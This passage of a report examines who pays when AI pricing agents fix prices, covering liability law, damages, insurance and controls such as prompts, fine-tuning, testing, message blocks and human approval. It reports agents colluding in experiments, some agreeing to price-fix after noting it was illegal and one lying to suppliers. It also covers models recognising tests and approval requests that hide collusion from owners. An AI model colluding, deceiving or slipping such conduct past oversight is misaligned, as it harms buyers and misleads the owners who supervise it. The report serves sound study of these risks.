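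In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a non-binding legal statement on how negligence might apply to AI harms. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". According to Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, however, developers of general-purpose models are unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger".

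None of this helps the buyers of water much. Whittaker notes that the statement excludes competition claims, and English courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered damages for the metal that spoiled in the furnace, but not for the profit it lost on metal it could not melt during the outage.

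US courts call their version the economic loss rule. In *East River* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, the Supreme Court rejected a product liability claim under maritime law because the product had damaged only itself. States have similar rules, and many apply them to strangers as well as customers. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2019 because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

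Judges restrict such claims partly because one careless act can cause financial losses with no clear limit. The buyers could reply that their loss is limited, since everyone who bought a bottle lost 80 cents. That is a reasonable argument for an exception, but a court would probably answer that competition law already gives the buyers a claim. The court would have even more reason to refuse if the agents had colluded only tacitly, because allowing the claim would make a developer pay for carelessly causing a price that the shops were free to charge.

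### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the damage unless the defendant rebutted that presumption. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

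In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

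Victims of cartels probably lost little from the withdrawal. The proposal would have helped them prove what caused a loss, but national law would still have decided which losses qualify for damages. French courts award damages for purely financial loss fairly readily and German courts mostly do not, so buyers in the two countries would still have had quite different chances of compensation.

### Why product liability does not cover an overcharge

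Under product liability law, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). The directive expressly counts software as a product, so it can apply to both a model and an agent built on that model.

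The directive makes it easier for victims to win claims. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The preamble also states that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour (Council of the EU, 2024), so a developer could not avoid liability simply by arguing that language models are unpredictable.

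However, the directive has a closed list of the damage it covers:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

An overcharge is not on the list, and the preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. Only people can claim, not companies, so PocketOS, the company whose production database an agent deleted, could not. A customer might have a claim against the developer if an online photo shop's agent deleted their family pictures.

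UK product liability is narrower still. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers a smart fridge with AI inside it, but not AI sold purely as software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, plans to review this. Even if reform extended the Act to software, it would still not cover an overcharge, because it too compensates only for injury and property damage.

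### Who pays the $120,000

Companies that took part in the same cartel are jointly and severally liable, so the buyers can collect the whole award from any of them. In the United States, the buyers can also recover their legal fees. If they sue only one water shop and win, that shop owes the full tripled damages of $120,000, six times the $20,000 it gained.

Under U.S. federal antitrust law, a company sued for price-fixing cannot make its co-conspirators pay a share of the damages. The Supreme Court settled this in *Texas Industries* (1981). A construction company had sued a single New Orleans concrete supplier for price-fixing, and the supplier wanted three alleged co-conspirators to contribute to any damages. The court unanimously held that federal law gives no such right and that only Congress could create one. It noted the argument that sharing would be fairer, and the opposing argument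 that the risk of paying all the damages is a stronger deterrent to joining a cartel.

The deterrence argument fits autonomous agents less well. An owner whose agent joins a cartel unprompted did not choose to collude, although the risk of liability might still make owners think harder about which agent to use. When the same dispute was before the court of appeals, in *Wilson P. Abraham Construction Corp. v. Texas Industries, Inc.*, Judge Morgan would have let unintentional violators seek contribution. The Supreme Court made no such exception, so an owner who knew nothing of the cartel has no more right to contribution than one who planned it.

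The rule also puts pressure on defendants to settle early. US courts generally triple the damages before subtracting a settlement, so if one shop settles for $20,000, the other still owes $100,000. A vendor found to have joined the cartel would be in the same position as the shops, and the buyers might single it out because it is the richest defendant.

EU law sets lower damages and lets the defendants share them. The EU's 2014 directive on competition damages (chapter *Effect of national decisions, limitation periods, joint and several liability*) still lets buyers collect the full amount from one company, which can then recover a contribution from the others according to their relative responsibility. Damages cover the actual loss plus interest and are not tripled. UK courts also award only the actual loss and divide it among the defendants by responsibility. The table shows what happens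 if the buyers sue only one of the two shops and the court considers both equally responsible.

| | United States (federal law) | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers receive | $120,000 plus legal fees | $40,000 plus interest |
| The shop can recover from the other shop | nothing | $20,000 |
| The shop's final cost, before fees and interest | $120,000 | $20,000 |

If a court found that the vendor had also taken part and was half responsible, the vendor would owe $20,000 and each shop $10,000. Judges would have little to guide them in setting that portion, because the vendor sells no water and so has no market share to compare with the shops'.

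Under the EU directive, a small business can be liable only to its own customers, but only if it had less than 5% of the market throughout and full liability would threaten to destroy it financially. Two shops that can together hold the price of water at $2.50 probably have much more than 5%. A shop is better protected if it reports the cartel first and receives immunity from fines. It then normally pays only its own customers, here $20,000, unless other customers cannot get full compensation elsewhere.

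### What contracts can and cannot shift

The shops' contracts with the vendor and the developer do not affect the buyers, who never signed them, but those contracts matter when a shop that has paid tries to recover the money. Clyde & Co expects contracts to be the main way AI companies and their customers divide liability. It notes that a developer may try to exclude liability for a customer's particular use, leaving the customer responsible for testing and oversight.

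Software companies also commonly cap their liability to a customer at roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous year. In Andon Labs' simulation, running GPT-6 Astra for a year cost $810. With a cap at that level, a shop facing a $120,000 bill would pay more than 99% of it, even if it proved that the developer had broken the contract. In the UK, a shop could challenge a cap in the developer's standard terms as unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. But a court might well find it reasonable for a company that charges $810 to refuse a risk many times larger.

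An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. A developer may ask for one from its customers, and a large retailer may be able to get one from a small vendor. Courts do not always enforce such promises for cartel losses. US judges have been reluctant to let a company pass on antitrust damages, because this would bring back the contribution that *Texas Industries* refused. In England, the supermarket chain Safeway sued its former directors and employees to recover a penalty for fixing dairy prices. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in 2010 because the company could not pass on a penalty for its own wrongdoing. DLA Piper likewise thinks that contracts generally cannot effectively exclude a developer's liability under EU competition law.

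Even an enforceable indemnity is worth only what the company behind it can pay. Clyde & Co warns that a single fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of businesses at once. A small vendor that had promised to cover all its customers might go bankrupt after paying the first few.

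## How liability should be divided

The business that deploys an agent should probably pay first for the agent's price-fixing, because it keeps the profit and decides what the agent may do. This works poorly if cartels are rarely detected or the business can't pay. Compulsory insurance would help when the business can't pay, and there is a good case for making developers pay a share when their models readily agree on prices in tests. Making the agent itself a legal person would add little. None of these proposals settles what to do when agents reach high prices without an agreement, because that is not illegal under current law.

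### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a business that weighs costs against benefits only if the business expects to lose at least as much as it gains. Let G be the gain from a cartel, m the penalty as a multiple of that gain, and p the probability of having to pay. The expected penalty is p × m × G, so the penalty deters if

p × m × G ≥ G, or p × m ≥ 1

The two water shops gain $40,000 between them. US courts triple the damages, so m is 3, and the damages deter only if at least one cartel in three has to pay them. If only one in five does, the expected cost is 0.2 × $120,000 = $24,000, and the shops still profit by $16,000 on average. In Europe, where buyers recover only their actual loss, the expected cost of damages at the same rate would be $8,000, so deterrence there depends much more on public fines.

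One in five is a realistic estimate of a cartel's chance of being detected. The American Antitrust Institute (2014) cites a literature review by Connor and Lande that puts the probability at 20–24%. Their *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* concludes that US sanctions should be about five times as high as they are. For Peru, *Probability of cartel detection* (2026) estimates a chance of 18% to 31% a year.

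A cartel with a 20% chance of being caught each year has about a two-in-three chance of being caught within five years. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* calculates that at this rate a fine must be at least five times the annual illicit profit, since the authorities take five years on average to find such a cartel. Tripled damages are therefore more of a threat to a long-running cartel than to the water shops, whose agreement lasted less than a year.

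Enforcement seems to deter more than these sums suggest. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, used evidence from legal cartels to estimate how much collusion there would be without enforcement. They concluded that enforcement prevents at least half of the potential harm, and probably two thirds. Fear of prison may explain part of the difference, but an owner who doesn't know about an agent's emails has little reason to fear it.

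With agents, the penalty has to give the owner a reason to take precautions. If one in five cartels has to pay and the two water shops split the bill, each shop pays $12,000 on average and gains $20,000 from colluding. The owner is better off if the agent colludes, so they have no financial reason to prevent it. If half of all cartels had to pay, each shop would lose $10,000 on average from colluding. A check that cut the chance of collusion from 30% to 10% would then be worth $2,000 to the owner.

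Agents can respond to penalties directly if the penalties come often enough. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues using DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt that led to higher prices, the agents' average price was 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Garra then deducted simulated damages from the sellers' profits, based on how much they had overcharged. The agents did not know about the penalty and saw only that their profits had fallen, but the figure dropped to 8%. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market reduced it only to 24%.

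Each condition had just seven runs, and the agents incurred the penalty period after period. A real judgment comes once, perhaps years later, when the shop may be using a different model, so an agent could hardly learn from it by trial and error.

### Shops that cannot pay

The formula also assumes that the shops can pay. Suppose each water shop is a limited company that pays its profits out to its owner every month and keeps $5,000 in the bank. The company cannot lose more than that $5,000, whatever a court awards. With a one-in-five chance of losing it, the company's expected loss is $1,000, against a gain of $20,000. Raising the damages from three times the loss to ten times would change nothing, because the company would still have only $5,000 to lose. It would need more than $100,000 at stake for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

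Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Agents could make such companies more common, because they let people run a business with few staff and little capital. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up whose founder gives a team of agents their initial instructions and then leaves them without human oversight. It notes that holding the founder liable for what the agents do could be difficult.

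### Who can prevent collusion, and who can pay

A good rule would put the cost of the harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, knows of the risk, profits from it and can pay. When a small shop uses an AI agent, usually no single party meets all four criteria.

| | How it can prevent collusion | What it knows | Its gain from the high price | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Choose another model or block emails to rivals | Little, unless it reads the tests or the logs | All the extra profit | Often not |
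| Outside operator | Change the settings and read the logs | Often the first to see an agreement | Usually none beyond its fee | Often not |
| Vendor | Build in a block for all its customers | Its own tests and customers' complaints | Some, if its fee rises with sales | Varies |
| Developer | Train the model to refuse | Its own and published tests | Very little | Usually |

### Strict liability for the deployer

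Under strict liability, the deployer would pay for its agent's illegal conduct even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Civil price-fixing law is already close to this. A strict rule would mainly affect shops that use outside contractors to run their agents, and claims such as negligent misrepresentation, where a careful business can currently avoid liability.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors reassign an AI system's share of the blame, argues that deployers should be liable for AI agents as employers are for employees. If a company is liable for a sales clerk but not for the software that replaces the clerk, the law rewards it for replacing staff. The study also cites Justice Roger Traynor's argument in *Escola*, a 1944 California case, that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Under strict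 liability, victims also don't have to reconstruct what happened inside the agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) favors examining how the person and the system divided the planning, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of that division is unavailable.

The main difficulty is that a shop cannot retrain a model and may not be able to pay damages. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds that owners who bear full liability will control their agents so tightly that the agents lose much of their usefulness. This objection is weaker for price-fixing than for other harms, because an agent can sell water without being able to email competing shops.

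*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that liability often comes only after the harm and does nothing by itself to stop an agent from taking a shortcut. But it also notes that organisations decide how much authority to give a system and what evidence to keep. This is a good reason to make the deployer pay first, provided that someone else must pay if the deployer can't.

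### A share for the developer

A developer can prevent far more collusion with one change than any shop can. If training explains why Claude Opus 5.5 refused to collude, whereas Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game, Anthropic protected the buyers of thousands of businesses at once. A developer can also spread the cost of liability across its customers. If it had to pay a quarter of each $120,000 award, and one customer in 1,000 led to such a case each year, the cost would be $30 per customer per year, compared with the $810 it cost to run GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year.

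Negligence law mostly excludes purely financial losses, such as an overcharge. *Law-Following AI* suggests that lawmakers could make an exception when an agent causes the loss by acting unlawfully. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes legal scholars' idea of making developers give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense. This remedy would take little from a developer whose only income from the cartel was its ordinary fee.

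Charging a developer for its model's "tendency" to collude is problematic because that tendency depends partly on the market. DeepSeek agents stopped keeping prices high when Keppo and colleagues made both of them short-sighted, and Lee's results varied widely with the mix of models. A developer could fairly object that it didn't control its customers' prompts or their rivals' choice of model.

This objection is strong for tacit collusion but weaker for explicit agreements. A model's answer to a written offer to fix prices is its own response, and a tester can make the same offer to every model. A developer's share of liability could depend on how its model responds in such a test. The rule would have to apply whether or not the developer had run the test, because otherwise developers would be safest not testing.

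### Dividing fault by the evidence

Courts could instead divide the bill according to what each party did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method that treats an agent's design as evidence of its makers' and users' fault, without treating the agent as a person. A court would examine three things:

- The goal that people gave the system, as evidence of intent.
- The system's ability to predict harm, including any warnings in its logs, as evidence of what its makers could have foreseen.
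- The safeguards, compared with the reasonable alternatives, as evidence of care.

The court then draws a diagram of the people, companies and agents involved, with arrows showing who influenced whom. It rates each arrow heavy, moderate or light. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material. If the developer rewarded speed over legality and ignored warnings in the logs, its arrow is heavy and the user's is light. A user who told the agent to get around access restrictions would also have a heavy arrow.

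In the water shop example, if an email to a rival had been flagged in the vendor's logs as possible price-fixing, and the vendor had built nothing to stop such emails, the vendor would bear a large share of the liability. A shop owner who had accepted the standard settings would bear a small share, but one who had switched off a safeguard would bear a larger share.

This proposal is the fairest to a careful business, but it is expensive. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to appoint technical experts, and one expert could easily cost more than the $40,000 the buyers lost. The ratings also leave a lot to judgment, though Mukherjee and Chang reply that courts already balance such factors in negligence cases. Under their method, nobody is at fault if the harm was unforeseeable and the safeguards were reasonable. They defend this as protection for honest innovators, but it leaves the victims to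 bear the loss.

Because warnings in the logs count against a developer, it might log less. Mukherjee and Chang therefore argue that legislatures should require record-keeping for high-risk systems. Congress would also have to change the law before courts could use the method to divide a US price-fixing award, since federal law does not let cartel members claim contribution from one another. Without that change, the method could at most help a court decide who had joined the cartel.

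### Compulsory insurance

If every deployer had to carry insurance, buyers could collect damages even if the shop had only $5,000 in the bank. Insurance could also encourage prevention. Suppose a shop would face a $120,000 award, on average, in one year out of 100 with one model and in one year out of 1,000 with another. Before the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $1,200 a year for the first model and $120 for the second. Even an owner who had never read a test report would have a reason to choose the safer model.

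Insurers cannot yet price policies this precisely. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the risk is hard to assess because AI systems are opaque, but they expect evidence about goals, warnings and safeguards to make it easier. They point to cyber insurance, which began with broad, expensive policies and developed into specialised ones that require particular security measures. The comparison is encouraging, but a widely used model that began to collude after an update could produce thousands of claims at once.

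Insurance can also weaken deterrence. An insured shop might keep its $20,000 while the insurer pays the buyers. The law could reduce this by letting the insurer recover the shop's gain, or by making the shop pay at least that much of any claim itself. Neither works if the owner has already spent the money, so insurers would still need to underwrite carefully.

### Making the agent a legal person

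A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Some scholars would give advanced AI systems a similar status. Mukherjee and Chang describe a proposal by Alicia Lai under which an AI system would carry insurance to compensate victims, while its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. Supporters argue that this gives victims a clear defendant when responsibility is hard to trace. In 2017, the European Parliament recommended exploring "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not adopt the idea.

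Critics including Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant reply that making an agent a legal person would shield the people behind it. A court cannot imprison an agent, and an agent owns only what somebody gives it. If the water shops' agents were legal persons with $500 each, the buyers could collect $1,000 of their $120,000, and the owners could keep whatever profit they had already withdrawn.

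Lawmakers can address the concern about money by requiring the owner to carry insurance, without making the agent a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that personhood matters only for an agent with no accountable person or company behind it, and proposes refusing to register such agents. Both water shops have owners who can be held accountable, so the buyers don't need the agents to be legal persons.

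### Giving the agent a duty to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* proposes that the law place duties on agents without giving them rights. Developers would have to design agents to refuse illegal acts, even ones that would profit their owners. The proposal concentrates on high-stakes uses, above all in government, and is more tentative about what the law should require of private businesses.

Designing agents to treat the ban on price-fixing as a rule has the advantage of not depending on catching anyone, because such agents don't weigh the fine against the profit. *Law-Following AI* gives similar reasons for not relying on liability alone, including that violations are hard to detect and that some companies cannot pay.

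*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects to placing a duty on software because an agent "can owe nothing", so the duty has to fall on someone else. Others worry that blaming the agent would excuse the people behind it. *Law-Following AI* replies that people would have their own duty to make sure their agents follow the law. In one version, anyone who deploys an agent that is not law-following would be strictly liable. Like Gervais and Nay, the paper would let courts infer an agent's intent from evidence such as its instructions and written reasoning.

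The more serious doubt is whether developers can build such agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that no one can reduce a trained model's behaviour to fixed rules the way programmers can with ordinary code. In the Arena, knowing that price-fixing was illegal did not reliably stop agents from doing it, and even Opus 5.5, which refused to collude, lied to suppliers. The proposal is also at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

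### Harm that no single agent caused

Sometimes the harm comes from several agents' combined behaviour. Suppose a water shop's main agent delegates pricing to a second company's agent and emails to a third company's agent. The email agent tells the rival shop about a planned price rise. The rival takes this as an invitation to raise its own price, and the pricing agent then follows it up to $2.50. Each agent did its task, and the shop's owner may not know that the pricing and email agents exist.

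Here the buyers may have a good claim against the shop, but the shop would struggle to show which of its suppliers was responsible. Srinivasan explains that product liability normally assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas an agent may choose its helpers during the job. She proposes a record of every handover between agents and a way to trace each agent to its developer. She suggests three possible rules for dividing the loss: full liability for each developer, shares according to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption seems the most practical, because that developer can limit which helpers its agent may choose and can dispute the presumption with its own records.

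Mukherjee and Chang would extend responsibility to companies that run platforms where agents interact. They argue that leaving these interactions unmoderated is a design choice, and that a court could ask whether the company made it carefully.

Liability for tacit collusion is harder to divide, because there may be no unlawful act. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that sellers using Q-learning can lock in high prices permanently without communicating, sharing data or receiving instructions to collude. Whether they do depends partly on the programs' initial estimates, which a vendor serving several competitors may have chosen. The vendor could perhaps prevent the harm with little effort by choosing different ones, but neither it nor the sellers have broken a rule.

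Lawmakers could make the shops hand over their extra profit, $20,000 each, without treating them as wrongdoers. But a court would have to estimate the competitive price, and a shop might have to give up profits it earned only because it had few rivals. Ordering the shops to change their agents would be fairer to them, but it would not repay the buyers.

### Whether heavy liability would keep useful agents out

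Agents could lower prices by making it cheaper to open a shop. In one of Garra's tests, a third seller joined the market and charged random prices around the old competitive level of $1.47. The two language-model sellers' average price fell from $1.73 to about $1.33. But most businesses run by agents have so far lost money, so the benefit to buyers is still largely hypothetical.

The benefit of letting an agent into a market could easily be smaller than the harm. Suppose an agent-run shop starts selling bottled water and lowers the price by 5 cents. On 1,000 bottles a week, buyers save $2,500 over 50 weeks. If the agents collude instead, buyers lose $40,000. On average, buyers gain only if the chance of collusion is below about 6%, so a liability rule that kept out agents above that level would benefit them.

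Liability can still be too heavy. A very high penalty for human cartels does little harm, because nobody needs to form one. But an agent's owner may have no way to rule out a cartel completely except by not using the agent. If two in three cartels had to pay triple damages, the expected penalty would be twice the buyers' loss, and some owners would give up agents that do more good than harm.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that legal uncertainty and high-profile failures discourage innovation more than clear standards do. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it. They accept that small firms may need help with compliance costs.

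Better records could allow lower penalties. If shops had to keep their agents' messages and four in five cartels were detected as a result, damages of 1.25 times the loss would be enough to deter collusion. Lawmakers could offer this lower multiple to owners who neither knew of an agreement nor ignored warnings, if they had kept the messages that would expose it.

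## Controls a business can place on its agent

An owner can stop an agent from emailing competitors by giving it no way to do so, and this is probably the most dependable control against explicit collusion. Tacit collusion is much harder to prevent. In experiments, an instruction not to collude brought one model's prices down to the competitive level, drove another's close to cost and pushed a third's up. A business therefore has to test its own agent before launch. After launch, it has to track prices over months, because approving them one at a time reveals very little.

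### The wording of the goal

The easiest control to apply is the sentence that sets the agent's goal. When Garra gave DeepSeek-V3.1 agents the two prompts from Fish and colleagues, prices averaged $1.73 with the prompt that stressed profitability and $1.40 with the one that mentioned that lower prices sell more. The competitive price was $1.47. At those averages, a seller earns about 39% less profit with the second prompt than with the first, and 15% less than it would under ordinary competition. GPT-4's prices stayed above the competitive level with both prompts, so the effect depends on the model.

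A business can also shorten the period over which the agent maximises profit. The short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents in Keppo and colleagues' tests charged about $1.05 for a product that cost $1, which earns sellers roughly a tenth of the competitive profit. Another drawback is that an agent that ignores future profit has even less reason to pay refunds.

A business could also change the profit figure given to its agent. Garra's simulated damages, which brought prices close to the competitive level, took only about 5% of profit by the end of the runs. A business could make a similar deduction in its internal accounts without paying anybody. However, Garra's formula compares each price with the competitive price, which a real shop does not know.

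The effect of a deduction depends on more than its size. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small DeepSeek model set fines for two sellers running on the same model, with instructions to fine them as little as possible. The fines took about 4% of profit, but the profit gain fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

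### Written bans on collusion

A business can next tell its agent not to collude. Three tests of this instruction, each with two sellers that could not exchange messages, gave very different results. Keppo and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* covers the other two models. The profit changes for GPT-5-mini come from applying the market's demand formula to the average prices.

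| Model | Average price without the ban | With the ban | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $1.55 | $1.47 | −9% |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.31 | $1.04 | −91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion parameters) | $1.67 | $1.90 | −11% |

GPT-5.4 did what an owner would want, charging the competitive price and giving up only the extra profit from collusion. GPT-5-mini cut its price too far. If a water shop's agent did the same, the shop would sell bottles for about $1.52 and make roughly $10 a week, compared with $100 under ordinary competition, and the owner would soon delete the instruction.

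With the small DeepSeek model, the ban raised the price buyers paid and lowered sellers' profits. Adding Wikipedia's description of how cartels work raised the price further, to $2.07. The researchers think the extra text made the model worse at finding a profitable price. An owner who checked only profits would have seen them fall and might have concluded that the ban was working.

*Institutional AI* tested a longer written ban in a market where two sellers choose how much of two products to supply, and can collude by each supplying only one. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, with 90 runs per condition. The average collusion score, on a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), was 3.1 without the ban and 3.0 with it. An agent can obey a ban on high prices by cutting its price, but specialising in one product may look like ordinary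 good business, which could explain why the ban had so little effect.

Enforcement worked much better, reducing severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A simple program checked both sellers' output for signs of market division, issued warnings, and then imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit. A shop cannot do this alone because it cannot fine its rival. Two shops that pooled their sales data to run such a system would create a new legal risk.

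None of these tests involved an emailed offer to fix prices. A rule against accepting such an offer is easier to state and check than a rule against high prices. Still, agents in the Arena made price-fixing deals after writing that the deals were illegal, so a business should not rely on the rule alone.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, so that the desired behaviour depends less on the prompt. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on 400 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They trained a "rational" version to maximise its own payoff and a "moral" version to weigh its payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

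They then put pairs of agents in the pricing market with the prompts from Fish and colleagues, in three runs of 300 rounds each. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds, with each seller's approximate profit per round at that price in brackets.

| Both sellers | Prompt stressing profitability | Prompt mentioning lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | $1.84 ($33) | $1.53 ($25) |
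| Rational version | $1.73 ($31) | $1.48 ($22) |
| Moral version | $1.64 ($29) | $1.44 ($21) |

The moral version charged the least with both prompts and earned about 15% less profit than the original model. With the first prompt, its price was still more than a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

It is not clear why moral training lowered prices. A seller that asks what would happen if both sellers charged its price should favour a high one, because that earns the two of them the most and the buyers are not players in the game. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three runs and could easily change with another model or another set of examples.

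Fine-tuning can also leave a business vulnerable to a rival that undercuts its price. When Lu and colleagues paired the moral agent with the rational one under the first prompt, the moral agent rarely changed its price. The rational agent charged about 3 cents less and earned roughly 7% more.

A more direct method adjusts a model's internal activity while it reasons. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, this lowered the average price set by the small DeepSeek model from $1.67 to $1.49, almost exactly the competitive level. It also worked on most of the other open models tested. A business can do this only with a model whose weights it can download and modify, and most small shops would need a vendor to do it.

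### Tests against rival agents

Since the same instruction can work or backfire, the deployer should test the exact combination of model, prompt and tools that it plans to use. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* sets out principles for official certification that also suit a private test:

- Run the agent against varied rivals, including copies of itself, sellers known to collude and sellers known to compete.
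- Judge it by the prices and profits it reaches, and require prices near the competitive level. Low profits alone are not enough, as the small DeepSeek model showed.
- Keep the test off the public internet and change it often, so that developers cannot train models to pass it.
- Repeat the test after any change to the prompt or the model.

To cover explicit collusion, the tester should also have a simulated rival email an offer to fix prices, in both blunt and friendly versions.

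Short tests can miss tacit collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' study, two DeepSeek agents took about 195 rounds on average to settle on a high price, and groups of four took 542. Tests with few runs can miss it too. If an agent colludes with probability r in each run, the chance of seeing no collusion in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Four runs without collusion, as with Claude Opus 5.5 in the Arena, cannot rule out a collusion rate of 50% at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty such runs rule out rates above 14%, and 50 rule out rates above 6%.

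Simple pricing tests are affordable. Garra's experiments cost about $100 for more than 80 runs of 300 periods each. But simulating 50 years of business with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $40,000, at $810 per simulated year. A vendor could pay for this once on behalf of all its customers, but a single water shop could not.

A good result is still only moderately reassuring. Newer models often recognise tests, and the real rival may use an agent that nobody included.

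### Limits on contact and data

Once the agent is running, the software around it can restrict whom it contacts. The owner approves a list of suppliers and allows replies to customers, and the software blocks messages to any other address. Unlike an instruction, this works even if the agent is inclined to collude. The software should also divert competitors' messages to a person, because just reading a proposal may create legal trouble in the EU.

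Blocking an agent's email to rivals still leaves other ways to coordinate. A rival can write while posing as a customer, both shops can deal with the same supplier or vendor, and the agents can watch each other's public prices.

A business can also withhold the rival's prices from its agent. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, this lowered prices but also reduced the agent's profit. In one run, the agent without rival data charged $1.60 and its rival charged $1.55. The agent earned about a quarter less than it would have if both had charged $1.80, and about 11% less than its rival. It still earned more than it would have under ordinary competition.

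Withholding data worked best when combined with a written ban on collusion. Two GPT-5-mini agents given unequal data and the ban charged an average of $1.44, which was 2% below the competitive price and far above the near-cost prices that the ban alone produced. This result comes from only five runs. The main drawback is that an agent can't match a rival's price cut if it lacks the data to see it.

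### Price bounds

A price ceiling limits the harm whatever the agent's reason for raising prices. If one water shop's software rejects any price above $1.90, the other shop has little to gain by charging $2.50, because most customers would switch. The largest overcharge across both shops over 50 weeks falls from $40,000 to about $10,000.

The ceiling should move with wholesale costs, or it will force the shop to sell at a loss when they rise. The shop also needs a price floor, mainly to prevent mistakes such as the office shop's sale of metal cubes below cost. The owner must choose both limits alone, since agreeing on either with the other shop would be price-fixing.

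The experiments on language-model agents do not show how well price ceilings work. An agent might treat the ceiling as a target, so that a $1.90 limit meant to prevent collusion becomes the normal price. A business could test for this before launch.

### What a person can usefully approve

Prompers and colleagues advise businesses to require human confirmation for high-risk actions. This is practical for rare actions, since a person can approve every contract, new supplier and refusal of a large refund. In Andon Labs' simulation, an agent running a single vending machine sent about 8 to 16 messages a day, few enough for an owner to read them all.

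Prices are harder for people to review because an agent can set so many of them. An agent that reprices 200 products every hour of a 12-hour day makes 2,400 decisions. Reviewing them at one minute each takes 40 hours, a day's work for five full-time people. Reading the reasoning behind each price takes far longer. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* considered having people read its agents' reasoning but used spot checks instead, because each condition produced 12,000 pieces of reasoning, averaging thousands of tokens.

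More reviewers would not solve the main problem, because collusion is a pattern in two shops' prices over time. Suppose the water price rises from $1.70 to $2.50 in eight steps of 10 cents. Each time, the agent asks the owner to approve the increase, explaining that the other shop has just raised its price and that matching it will increase profit. The explanation is true, the step is small and no email suggests a deal, so a careful owner could approve all eight. The same thing may be happening at the other shop, whose owner also sees only one shop's requests.

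Approval also depends on the owner, who gains from the higher price and so has no financial reason to object. If a request mentions a message from the rival, an owner who previously knew nothing could knowingly join an agreement by approving it.

Requiring approval for cumulative changes would be more useful. For example, the software could hold for approval any price more than 10% above its level three months earlier, after allowing for higher costs. At the water shop, this would stop the second step, to $1.90. The owner would then look at a chart of both shops' prices and the wholesale cost. The chart cannot prove collusion, but unlike any of the eight requests, it would show a rise that costs do not explain.

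### Logs and the agent's stated reasoning

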